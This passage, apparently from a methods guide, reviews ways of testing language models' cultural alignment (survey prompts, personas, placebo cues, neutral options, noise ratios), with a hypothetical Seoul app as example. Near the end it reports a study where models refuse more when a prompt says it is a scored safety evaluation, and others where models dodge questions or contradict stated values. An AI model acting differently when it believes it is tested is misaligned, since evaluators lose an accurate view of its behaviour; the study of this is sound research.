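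Leiter and colleagues also warn that ExCAM may be biased towards majority opinion. If a model plays a Malaysian and answers a survey question with "not well at all", ExCAM counts this as an error because more Malaysians chose "not too well".

#### One scored message

Suppose a model writes this refusal for the student in Seoul, translated here from Korean:

> Dear Professor, thank you for inviting me to dinner on Friday. I am unable to come. As a Korean, I know that refusing an elder brings shame, and I beg your forgiveness. See you around!

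A report in ExCAM's format might look like the table below. The entries are invented, and Korean readers would have to confirm them.

| Marked words | Type | Severity | Explanation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As a Korean, I know that refusing an elder brings shame" | Stereotype | Major | The student has no reason to explain Korean culture to a Korean professor, and the shame is exaggerated | −5 |
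| "See you around!" | Tone | Minor | Too casual for a professor, especially after a formal apology | −1 |

The total is −6, but it becomes −2 if one reader considers the stereotype minor, so the choice of weights matters as much as finding the error. The message also gives no reason and suggests no other date. If those omissions are faults, the format handles them badly, because there are no words to mark. A rubric with items for the reason and the alternative date would catch both. An entity counter would do worst, since it might count the word "Korean" as evidence that the message suits Korea.

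### Grading the support for a reading

All these methods rely on readers roughly agreeing on what is wrong. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, start from literary criticism, where experts often disagree about what a passage means but can still recognise a well-argued reading. They propose grading the argument separately from the conclusion.

Their example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". Old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem. Readers can connect the heavenly image with her failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the thought of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. The two readings can coexist, and a model could defend either one.

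Experts would make three separate judgements of a model's answer:

1. whether it contains plain errors, such as invented evidence;
2. how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading and deals with alternatives;
3. how plausible they find the reading.

The record keeps each expert's judgement and reasons instead of a majority vote. The experts then challenge the answer and see how the model revises it. A good model should give up a weak claim when challenged but keep a sound one. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model could learn to sound cautious without improving its evidence, or become so compliant that it drops any interpretation an expert challenges.

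In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for this kind of evaluation. They want benchmarks to be repeated, to involve people as well as machines, and to measure the context in which a text is used. They think a cultural task has no single solution, so models shouldn't be scored by how closely they match an answer key.

With this method, a developer would ask the model to justify its choices in the Seoul message. The model might leave out the reason for refusing and explain that a detailed excuse would sound defensive. One Korean reader may agree while another would still want a reason, but both can judge whether the explanation fits the relationship and the wording of the invitation. Their judgments would show the developer whether they disagree about manners or about this particular student, which a simple vote on the draft would not.

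If three experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 100 answers, evaluating one model takes 100 hours of expert time, and a second round would add to that. The experts need to know the language and the setting, and Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that the habits of the experts' profession can exclude other views. Hershcovich and colleagues present no results for any model, and say researchers still have to test whether experts can make these judgements reliably. The student also needs only the message, and a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model produced it.

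Interpretive grading is therefore too expensive for comparing a dozen models every month, and unnecessary for drafts that every reader rejects. It makes most sense for a few drafts on which readers disagree. A developer could have Korean students and professors rate 200 drafts with a simple rubric, then ask them to explain their ratings of the 20 they disagreed about most. Their reasons could show whether the rubric should accept both kinds of message.

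## Prompting strategies and what each one measures

The developer of the Seoul app can ask a model what it thinks of deference, put the question in Korean, or tell the model to answer as a 46-year-old woman from Busan. The answers may differ, and they support different claims. A tester might want to know the model's default behaviour (what it does when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to give), what it knows when asked, or how well it can imitate a particular person.

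### Seven ways to ask

The table applies each prompt to a survey question about authority, adapted from the World Values Survey, and to a knowledge question about gifts.

| Prompt | Survey question | Knowledge question | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural cue | Would more respect for authority be a good thing or a bad thing, or would you not mind? | What do guests usually bring to a professor's home? | Default behaviour |
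| Local language | 앞으로 권위를 더 존중하게 된다면 좋은 일입니까, 나쁜 일입니까, 아니면 상관없습니까? | 교수님 댁을 방문하는 손님은 보통 무엇을 가져갑니까? | Default behaviour towards people who write in Korean |
| Named nationality | How would an average person in South Korea answer this: would more respect for authority be a good thing or a bad thing, or would you not mind? | What do guests in South Korea usually bring to a professor's home? | Knowledge on request |
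| Detailed persona | You are a married woman of 46 from Busan, South Korea. You have a degree and see yourself as lower middle class. Answer as this person: would more respect for authority be a good thing or a bad thing, or would you not mind? | The same description, then: what do guests usually bring to a professor's home? | Ability to imitate |
| Anthropological | Written out below | Written out below | Ability to imitate, with help |
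| Multiple choice | Would more respect for authority be (1) a good thing, (2) a bad thing, or (3) something you don't mind? Reply with a number only. | What do guests in South Korea usually bring to a professor's home: (1) fruit, (2) cash, (3) a book, or (4) nothing? Reply with a number only. | Whatever the cue supports, but only for picking an answer |
| Free answer | What do you think about more respect for authority? Reply in a few sentences. | What do guests in South Korea usually bring to a professor's home? Reply in your own words. | Whatever the cue supports, for answers the model produces itself |

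An anthropological prompt puts some general advice about culture in front of a persona and tells the model to reason before it answers:

> Insiders and outsiders understand the same question differently. People's answers depend on their home, language, family ties, values, experiences, income, class and age, and on the times they live in. No culture is better than another. Small differences in wording matter too. You are a married 46-year-old woman from Busan, South Korea, with a degree, and you see yourself as lower middle class. Explain in one paragraph how this person would approach the question, then give her answer on a new line. Would more respect for authority be (1) a good thing, (2) a bad thing, or (3) something you don't mind?

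For the knowledge question, only the last sentence changes, to "What do guests usually bring to a professor's home?"

The first five prompts vary the cultural cue and the last two vary the form of the answer, so anyone designing a test has to choose both. Translation can also add a cue. The Korean words for "professor" and "home" in the table, for example, are honorific, which hints at deference before the model answers.

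Leaving out the cue doesn't make a prompt neutral. The default prompt in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* tells the model to answer "without adopting a culture or persona", but it also says that the model is taking part in a cultural values evaluation, which may make it more cautious than it would be with a user. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues had nine models rate texts for politeness and offensiveness without describing a rater. Most models' ratings were closer to those of White participants than to those of other groups.

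### Probabilities and written answers

With a multiple-choice question, the tester can run the model once and read the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" as the next token, if the software shows them. The tester can also have the model answer many times and count how often it gives each answer.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reads the probabilities that 23 models assign to each point on a five-point scale, with and without a description of the rater in the prompt. This gives a whole distribution at once, which suits comparisons with survey percentages.

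But the probabilities of the answer options can give a false picture of what users see. Suppose a model gives "1" (a good thing) a probability of 0.30, "2" 0.06, "3" 0.04, and "As", the start of "As an AI, I have no opinion", the other 0.60. A tester who looks only at the three options and rescales them to 75%, 15% and 10% will report that the model strongly favours respect for authority, even though a user who asks the same question will get a refusal six times out of ten.

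Answer probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The probabilities depend on the steps written in that run, so the tester has to average over many runs anyway.

When researchers count written replies, the spread of answers can have different sources. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* sampled its default and country prompts up to 20 times per survey question at a temperature of 1.0, but ran each persona once at 0.2. The spread for the default and country prompts comes from randomness in word selection, while the spread for the personas comes largely from differences between them, so similar spreads would not mean the same thing.

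### Asking in the local language

In their 2024 study of Egypt and the United States, AlKhamissi and colleagues expected models to match Egyptian respondents better when prompted in Arabic than in English. The table shows the average percentage match between the models' answers and those of real respondents, with partial credit for close answers on ordered scales.

| Model | Egypt, in English | Egypt, in Arabic | US, in English | US, in Arabic |
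|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

AceGPT is Llama 2 with further training in Arabic and English. Prompting in Arabic made Llama 2's answers match Egyptians' answers less closely, but made AceGPT's match them more closely. This suggests that prompting in the local language helps only if the model has learnt enough from text in that language. The extra training also lowered AceGPT's score on the American survey in English by more than nine points.

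These scores leave out every case where an Egyptian and the matched American gave the same answer. This is a reasonable way to tell two cultures apart, but it magnifies the effect of language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues counted all the answers, GPT-3.5's gain from Arabic prompts fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and mT0's gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 0.7.

Every prompt, whatever its language, also described a person from a named place in Egypt or the United States. The study therefore measures what Arabic adds to a persona, and can't show that Arabic alone makes a model answer like an Egyptian. Translation alone did not have that effect on the model Durmus and colleagues tested.

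Some of the questions had also lost their meaning. The researchers didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write questions from short descriptions. The World Values Survey asks people which groups they would not like as neighbours and records each group as "mentioned" or "not mentioned". One of ChatGPT's versions asks whether neighbours of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood", so the answers are not evidence about tolerance, whatever language the question is asked in.

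#### Language as the only cue

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese without naming a country. They asked the models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. GPT-3.5 labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the share in real surveys across topics. This tests default behaviour, because the prompt's language is the only hint about whose opinions to imagine.

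One study tested whether models that handle a language better also match its speakers' values better. Among three of Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those that handled the language better also matched its speakers' values better in all four languages tested. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the link was positive and statistically significant only in English. It was close to zero in Danish and negative in Dutch. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones. Three models leaned towards American values in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

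The study covers only three models per family, and Gemma's language skills improve with size, so it can't separate the effects of size and language skill. Still, the OpenAI results are a clear counterexample to the idea that greater fluency brings closer alignment.

A model's consistency between runs predicted its alignment better than its language skills did. This is partly a statistical effect, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. If two runs correlate at only 0.36, the model's expected correlation with the survey can't exceed √0.36 = 0.6, even if its average answers are perfect. The best alignment scores in the study were around 0.4.

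### Personas and anthropological prompting

A persona prompt is the most demanding of the seven because AlKhamissi and colleagues compare each answer with that of one real person. Models matched people with more education and higher social class better than the rest. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares several ways of introducing the person across five open models and 15 demographic groups. It finds that an interview format, or a name that hints at the group, can reduce stereotyping and improve the match. A poor result from one persona prompt may therefore be due to its wording, and a good result may not generalize. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, treat reliable steering as an assumption to test.

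AlKhamissi and colleagues modelled anthropological prompting on fieldwork, in which researchers spend a long time with the people they study. They tried it on GPT-3.5 in English, using the Egyptian respondents. Compared with the ordinary persona prompt, it raised the score with partial credit from 48.3% to 51.0% and exact matches from 24.4% to 28.4%. The scores also became more even across social classes and levels of education. The persona prompt had an advantage in this comparison, because its score used the majority of five replies while the anthropological prompt got only one.

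However, the new prompt added both advice about culture and an instruction to reason before answering. Reasoning alone might have produced the whole gain, and the study has no condition that would rule this out. A simple control would keep the persona and the request for a paragraph of explanation but remove the advice about culture. This control matters more now because reasoning models work through a question before answering even without being told to.

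### House numbers as a placebo

Naming a country in a prompt can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to culture, because any added words change the output probabilities. To control for this, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, used placebos, as in a drug trial. They prompted models with four cultural cues (a country, a personal name, a favourite food and a word for "wife") and five cues that should matter little or not at all (a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number).

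For each kind of cue, the study used 30 examples and five wordings, and combined these with 50 questions from each of four datasets, which produced 270,000 answers per model. Two of the datasets depend on culture: EtiCor, which covers etiquette, and CALI, which covers inferences that differ between the United States and India. The science questions from MMLU shouldn't depend on culture, and supposedly the everyday moral judgements in ETHICS shouldn't either.

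To measure variation, they counted how many of the five wordings produced a given answer with each cue, then took the variance of the 30 counts. If half the countries produce "acceptable" with all five wordings and the other half with none, the variance is 6.25. If all the countries produce the same count, the variance is zero.

A model that used the cues sensibly would vary its answers most when given cultural cues on cultural questions. Only GPT-4 came close to this. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with irrelevant cues as with cultural ones. Adding a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama 3's 50 answers to science questions. "India" changed seven and "biryani" changed 14.

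Llama's explanations suggest how this happens. In one case, the question was how someone learning the programming language Groovy would judge a person who picked a neighbour's prized roses. Llama classed the statement as acceptable because it was grammatical. With Java in place of Groovy, it evaluated the act morally and classed it as unacceptable. When prompted to be Jamaican, Llama gave a wrong answer, in Jamaican dialect, to a question about DNA. Mistral chose the same wrong option in standard English, so the Jamaican cue changed the dialect of Llama's answer with no sign of better knowledge.

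The placebo test measures how much answers change but not whether they improve. A model's answers could vary as much with planets as with countries and still be more accurate about etiquette when the prompt names the country. The study therefore shows that a change in the answer proves very little, not that cultural prompting is useless. Some of the cues are also doubtful. For example, the word for "wife" that Mukherjee and colleagues assign to Japan, *qi*, is Chinese.

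Irrelevant details in a prompt may affect stronger models less. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude irrelevant details, such as a house number, before they rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. The ratings didn't differ notably from those given without any details. Based on this and GPT-4's results, I expect a smaller placebo effect in current reasoning models, but a tester can check with a few hundred prompts.

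### Closed and open questions

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, argue that multiple choice hides how well models match a culture. They had five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, play a 52-year-old married man from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. They asked each question in four ways: with the survey's options, with the options reversed, as a statement the model had to take a clear stance on, and as a statement it could respond to freely. GPT-4o converted the free answers into survey options, and its choices matched the researchers' in 95.7% of a sample of 200.

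On the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, in English, one of the open formats gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. This is weak evidence that open formats score higher, because two of the four formats are open, and if format made no difference, they would still give the best score in at least 10 of 15 combinations about 15% of the time. The average score was 66.8% with the survey's options and 70.3% with the freest format. For Germany, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with the survey's options (89.4%), but for the United States it scored highest when it had to take a stance (75.8%). The Bengali results don't add usable evidence, because three of the four columns repeat the English scores shifted by one place, which looks like a copying error.

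The closed and open versions differ in wording as well as format. In the closed version, the model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the open version, it comments on the claim that abortion is always justifiable. Someone who rejects that claim could belong at 1 or at 8 on the scale, so GPT-4o has to guess the rating. For Hofstede's questions, the open version has the model comment on what is important to "the Germans", so it measures knowledge of Germany instead of values.

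Open answers reveal a reluctance to give opinions that a forced choice conceals. For Germany and the United States, the models gave no classifiable opinion in about 5% to 7% of cases, mostly on God and abortion. For Bangladesh this never happened. Kabir and colleagues think the evasions accurately reflect societies that leave such matters to the individual. An equally good explanation is that models are cautious by default and become less so when they play someone they assume to be devout. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a different pattern in Mistral, which answered directly as an American or Canadian but hesitated to play someone from Cuba or Jamaica.

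Other studies disagree about how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Moore and co-authors, who found models fairly consistent between multiple choice and open questions. In *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, Lee, Yi and colleagues side with Kabir and colleagues on the principle, arguing that multiple choice tests what a model knows about values, not which values guide its writing. Their method, DOVE, compares how often themes such as duty or independence appear in texts by people and by models. In a test of 12 models and four cultures, it predicted culturally related behaviour better than existing methods. That is a good reason to favour open prompts for the Seoul app, which writes messages.

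### Control prompts

A model that changes its answers when a prompt names a country isn't necessarily showing cultural knowledge. Suppose it says more respect for authority would be a good thing in 40 of 100 replies when the prompt has no cue, and in 70 of 100 when the prompt mentions South Korea. If mentioning house number 44 instead raises the count to 62, an irrelevant detail accounts for up to 22 of the 30 additional replies. If mentioning Norway also raises it to 70, the model may be reacting to the mention of any country.

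A better test is whether the Korean cue moves the answers towards Korean survey data in particular. Let *S*(cue, country) be the similarity between the model's answers under a cue and the survey answers from a country. Then

specific gain = [*S*(Korea, Korea) − *S*(Korea, Norway)] − [*S*(house, Korea) − *S*(house, Norway)]

If the Korean cue gives similarities of 0.72 to Korea and 0.60 to Norway, and the house number gives 0.65 and 0.66, the specific gain is 0.12 − (−0.01) = 0.13. A gain near zero means the Korean cue separated Korean answers from Norwegian ones no better than the house number did. The tester should use the same sentence for every cue ("The person answering lives in …") so that only the detail changes, and should include questions on which the two countries differ.

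Questions that don't depend on culture are a useful second check. If mentioning "South Korea" in the prompt changes the model's answers to arithmetic questions, some of its effect on the survey answers is probably noise too.

A model with a large specific gain may still exaggerate in the way Durmus and colleagues found for Russia, so the tester also has to look at the spread of answers.

A model may fail to generate a cultural group's answers because the task itself is too hard. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury) therefore reverses the task by showing the model the answers and asking it to identify the group, which is easier because there are fewer possible replies. A model that recognises Korean answers but can't produce them has some of the relevant knowledge but struggles to use it.

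### A minimum set for each purpose

| Claim to test | Prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| How the model treats Korean users by default | Realistic requests in Korean that name no country, with free answers | The same requests in English |
| Whether it knows a Korean custom | A question that names South Korea, with a free answer, in Korean and English | The same question with no country, and with a country where the custom differs |
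| Whether it can predict Korean opinion | "How would people in South Korea answer?", with options, recording the share of each | No cue, a house number, and another country |
| Whether it can imitate individual Koreans | Personas based on real respondents, with options | The country alone, and personas paired with the wrong respondents |
| Whether anthropological prompting helps | The full prompt | The persona alone, and the persona with an instruction to reason |

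Persona prompts need controls because a model can score reasonably well by giving the same answer for every Korean persona. For example, suppose a model is asked to answer as a woman from Busan. If its score stays the same when the tester compares its answers with those of a retired Korean farmer instead, the model has ignored the woman's age, class and education.

The developer in Seoul should begin with the strategy in the first row. Fifty requests, each written in both languages and answered five times, produce 500 drafts, and Korean readers can grade a sample of them. If the Korean drafts are poor, the strategy in the second row can help the developer find out why. If the model can explain how students decline a professor's invitation but doesn't follow that practice in its draft, it may need only a better system prompt.

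## Checking that a result is reliable and valid

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when the tester repeats it, or rewords it without changing its meaning. It is valid if it measures what the tester claims. If a model approves of respect for authority in one run and disapproves in the next, the developer in Seoul has no result to report. If it approves every time only because it always picks the first option, the result is reliable but not valid, because it doesn't measure the model's attitude to authority.

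### Reversing the answer options

Khan and Casper tested three assumptions behind survey comparisons. Stability means trivial changes to a test don't affect the result. Extrapolability means agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. They used five models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

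One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered answers and results from 15 countries. The test reversed the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". Separately, it had the models reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

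The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because a country's average can move by a hundredth, while a model that gives a single answer has to move a whole step, or 0.33. Even so, a model would have to move one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions to reach 0.114, which is a lot for a change that shouldn't matter. A bigger limitation is that the study didn't give people the reversed options. People's answers also depend on how a survey presents the question, and Libovický cites work by Rupprecht and co-authors in which rewording produced human-like biases in models.

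### Rating cover letters

Khan and Casper also used a simulated hiring task to look for preferences that models reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from technology applicants in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, without changing the content. The models then judged 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers changed four things about the task, and the table gives the size of each effect. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level. The columns use different formulas, so sizes aren't always comparable across them.

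| Dimension | Comparing letters or rating each alone | 4, 5 or 6 points on the scale | Manager, applicant or career coach | Giving reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
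| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant. Asking for reasons greatly changed the ratings for long-term orientation but barely changed those for power distance, the dimension closest to deference, so a tester can't assume that a check on one subject covers the others.

Some of these changes also alter the task. The hiring manager in the prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", a phrase missing from the other two roles. Such a manager has a good reason to prefer a forward-looking applicant, and the role made the most difference on long-term orientation. GPT-4o also wrote all the letters, so they reflect how that model portrays a collectivist applicant.

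### Generalising and steering

To test extrapolability, Khan and Casper had each model play a typical person from each of 13 countries, out of 65, and answer Hofstede's questions. They grouped the countries using only some of the six dimensions, then using all six, and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 only with most of them.

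The human data showed the same pattern, so part of the problem is Hofstede's scheme, in which a country's score for individualism is a poor predictor of its score for indulgence. Because each model covered different countries, the experiment also mixes differences between countries with differences between models. Even so, a model that matches Koreans on questions about authority may not match them on questions about leisure.

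To test steerability, the researchers had the models answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers by the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models' answers are as close to people's as different countries' answers are to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, and 1.94 with a prompt optimised by software on half of the questions. Khan and Casper conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model told to imitate it.

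However, national averages lie close together because averaging removes the differences between individuals. Suppose that two countries' averages typically differ by 0.1 on a question, and that a person's answer is typically 0.3 away from their own country's average. A real citizen would then have a ratio of about 3. By that standard, a ratio of 6.14 is still poor, but 1.94 is no worse than a real person's. The test needs to compare the models' answers with those of individual respondents before it can show that the models' answers are "un-humanlike", as Khan and Casper call them.

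### Offering a neutral option

*Utility Engineering* (2025) made models choose between outcomes such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. From the choices, the researchers estimated the utility of *N* lives in country *X*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

They then calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 0.7 higher for the second, one life in the second country is worth e^0.7, or about two, lives in the first. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

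Khan and Casper asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. They averaged the ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication. They attribute the ranking largely to the forced choice.

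A neutral answer could mean that the model is indifferent, or it could hide a preference. If GPT-4o were completely indifferent, its forced choices should have been random or depended only on the order of the options, with no country favoured overall. Some countries were favoured, so something systematic affected its choices. "No preference" is also the obvious safe reply for a model trained not to rank nationalities. However, the forced choice may also measure something other than preference, if the model infers from the country who would otherwise get help.

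Changing the number of people in each country would help show whether a model answers "no preference" because it values all lives equally or because it is avoiding the question. If it values them equally, it should prefer saving two people in one country to saving one in another, whichever country has the two. If it still answers "no preference", it is avoiding the question.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied neutral answers in 24 models. The models compared pairs drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and chose between actions in dilemmas. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the values, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. With those answers discarded, the value rankings better predicted forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also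 give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained. This suggests that a neutral option on a questionnaire filters out weak preferences, as long as enough answers are left to rank.

Some biases persist even when models can choose a neutral answer. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), models judged rival national accounts of historical events and could answer that both were equally correct. Qwen2.5 72B still sided with the United States against Britain 61% of the time. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) instead compares how often models name a country as the less cooperative one with an estimate of how often an unbiased judge would. In six of eight tests, every model named China more often than the estimate. Random noise wouldn't produce such agreement,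 but a flawed estimate could.

A tester should therefore report results both with and without the neutral option. Results without it matter more for an agent that must choose, and results with it matter more for a chatbot that can decline to take sides.

Khan and Casper ran a limited set of experiments of their own, and they accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances. They don't think cultural tests are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking format afterwards, and invite others to try to overturn the results.

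### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad checked how precisely the Inglehart-Welzel map can place a model. They asked 12 models the map's ten questions in English, using 30 system prompts that combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. The Western lean persisted in all ten models they could place, but the models' exact positions were much less certain. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o only 0.45 units from the Netherlands.

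To decide whether an answer is precise enough to interpret, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term is the standard deviation of the answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. The second is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the "cultural signal", and a ratio above 1 counts as a failure.

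Suppose the seed noise is 0.3, the prompt noise 0.8 and the signal 1.0. Adding the two kinds of noise and dividing by the signal gives a ratio of 1.1, so the question fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, adding their standard deviations overstates the total. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead gives √(0.09 + 0.64), or about 0.85, and the same question passes. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the stricter method, simple addition, under which 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%) failed. The other method would give a lower figure.

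The word "signal" is also misleading, because σ_culture is the spread of average answers between the 12 models, not between countries. If all the models gave nearly the same answer about national pride, the signal would be close to zero and even a very steady model could fail. Adding one model with unusual answers to the panel would increase the signal, and other models might then pass even though their answers hadn't changed. To find out whether a model is closer to South Korea than to Norway, a tester should compare the noise with the gap between those countries. In the example, a gap of 2.0 would lower the stricter ratio to 0.55.

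A low ratio doesn't make a result valid, as Nguyen and Ahmad point out. GPT-4o mini was one of the steadiest models, with a median ratio of zero, but its position on the self-expression axis was 6.05, far beyond GPT-4o's 3.66. It gave the maximum score for the acceptability of homosexuality every time, which is consistent but may only reflect a tendency to choose the end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did well overall, partly because the researchers ran it only at deterministic settings and recorded its seed noise as zero. On the homosexuality question, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the first one.

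#### Refusals

Three of the 120 possible combinations have no ratio because the model refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, the Arabic-focused model, refused the one on national pride. Neither model has a position on the map. If the researchers had recorded refusals as answers with no variation, these models would have looked perfectly reliable on some of the most divisive questions.

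Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make its results worse. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's original wording, "How important is God". The reworded question had a median ratio of 1.45, the worst of the ten questions. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

Models may also refuse more when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a note to prompts in six languages. When the note described the conversation as a scored safety evaluation, refusals rose by 13.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones. The prompts weren't survey questions, but calling a survey a "cultural values evaluation" in the prompt could plausibly have a similar effect.

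### Repeating the question

Libovický had four small models answer 143 World Values Survey questions, either with a number alone or after explaining their reasoning. In some runs, the software always took the most probable next word, and in others it sampled among the likely ones. The table gives the mean squared difference between the models' answers and Americans' average answers, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

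| Model | Number only, most probable | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, most probable | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Depending on which set-up they choose, a researcher could report that Mistral is about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or that it is further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

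Sampling brought every model closer to the American average, and having the models reason before answering helped three of the four when combined with sampling. Libovický recommends this combination, partly because it resembles normal chatbot use. That is a better reason than the closer match. A closer match doesn't show that a set-up is more accurate, since the test is meant to measure the model's true distance from Americans. The developer in Seoul should use the same settings as the finished app and fix them before seeing any results.

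Libovický writes that sampling often made Kullback-Leibler divergence two or three times higher, but his published figures for the United States show lower divergence with sampling in seven of eight comparisons.

He also estimates how many times a tester needs to repeat a question. The mean squared difference stabilized after about 100 sampled answers, and the divergence took several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he lists used one to ten. If a model's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of five answers has a margin of error of about 0.26, which is larger than most differences between countries. With 100 answers, the margin is about 0.06.

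#### Structure

Libovický's self-correlation distance measures how much the correlations between a model's answers differ from those between people's answers. If three pairs of questions have correlations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among people, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 across a model's runs, the differences are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.17. The published distances cover far more pairs and must include some scaling, so they are useful only in comparison with one another.

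In the set-up where Mistral came closest to American averages, it matched the American structure poorly, at 1.62. In the same set-up, Llama 3 was further from the averages but closer in structure, at 1.29. No model in any set-up came as close to the American pattern as the human populations came to one another. One reason may be that each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, with its earlier answers still in context. Shuffling the questions would show how much this affects the results.

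### Checking answers against behaviour

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. The study covers 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic, such as India with work. In the first task, a model stated how far it agreed with a value. In the second, it picked one of two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The seven models' choices contradicted their statements in 14% to 19% of cases.

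The study's headline scores look much worse, ranging from 0.14 to 0.67 for individual countries. They are F1 scores, which here count only agreement on rejecting a value:

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

*B* is the number of cases where the model rejects the value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Suppose a model accepts the value in both tasks in 80 of 100 cases, rejects it in both in 5, and contradicts itself in 15. It is consistent in 85% of cases, but its F1 is only 10/25, or 0.40. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that F1 tends to be low when most answers are "agree". But F1 does reflect a failure that the percentages don't show. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself 1,421 times, and in 1,385 of those cases it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

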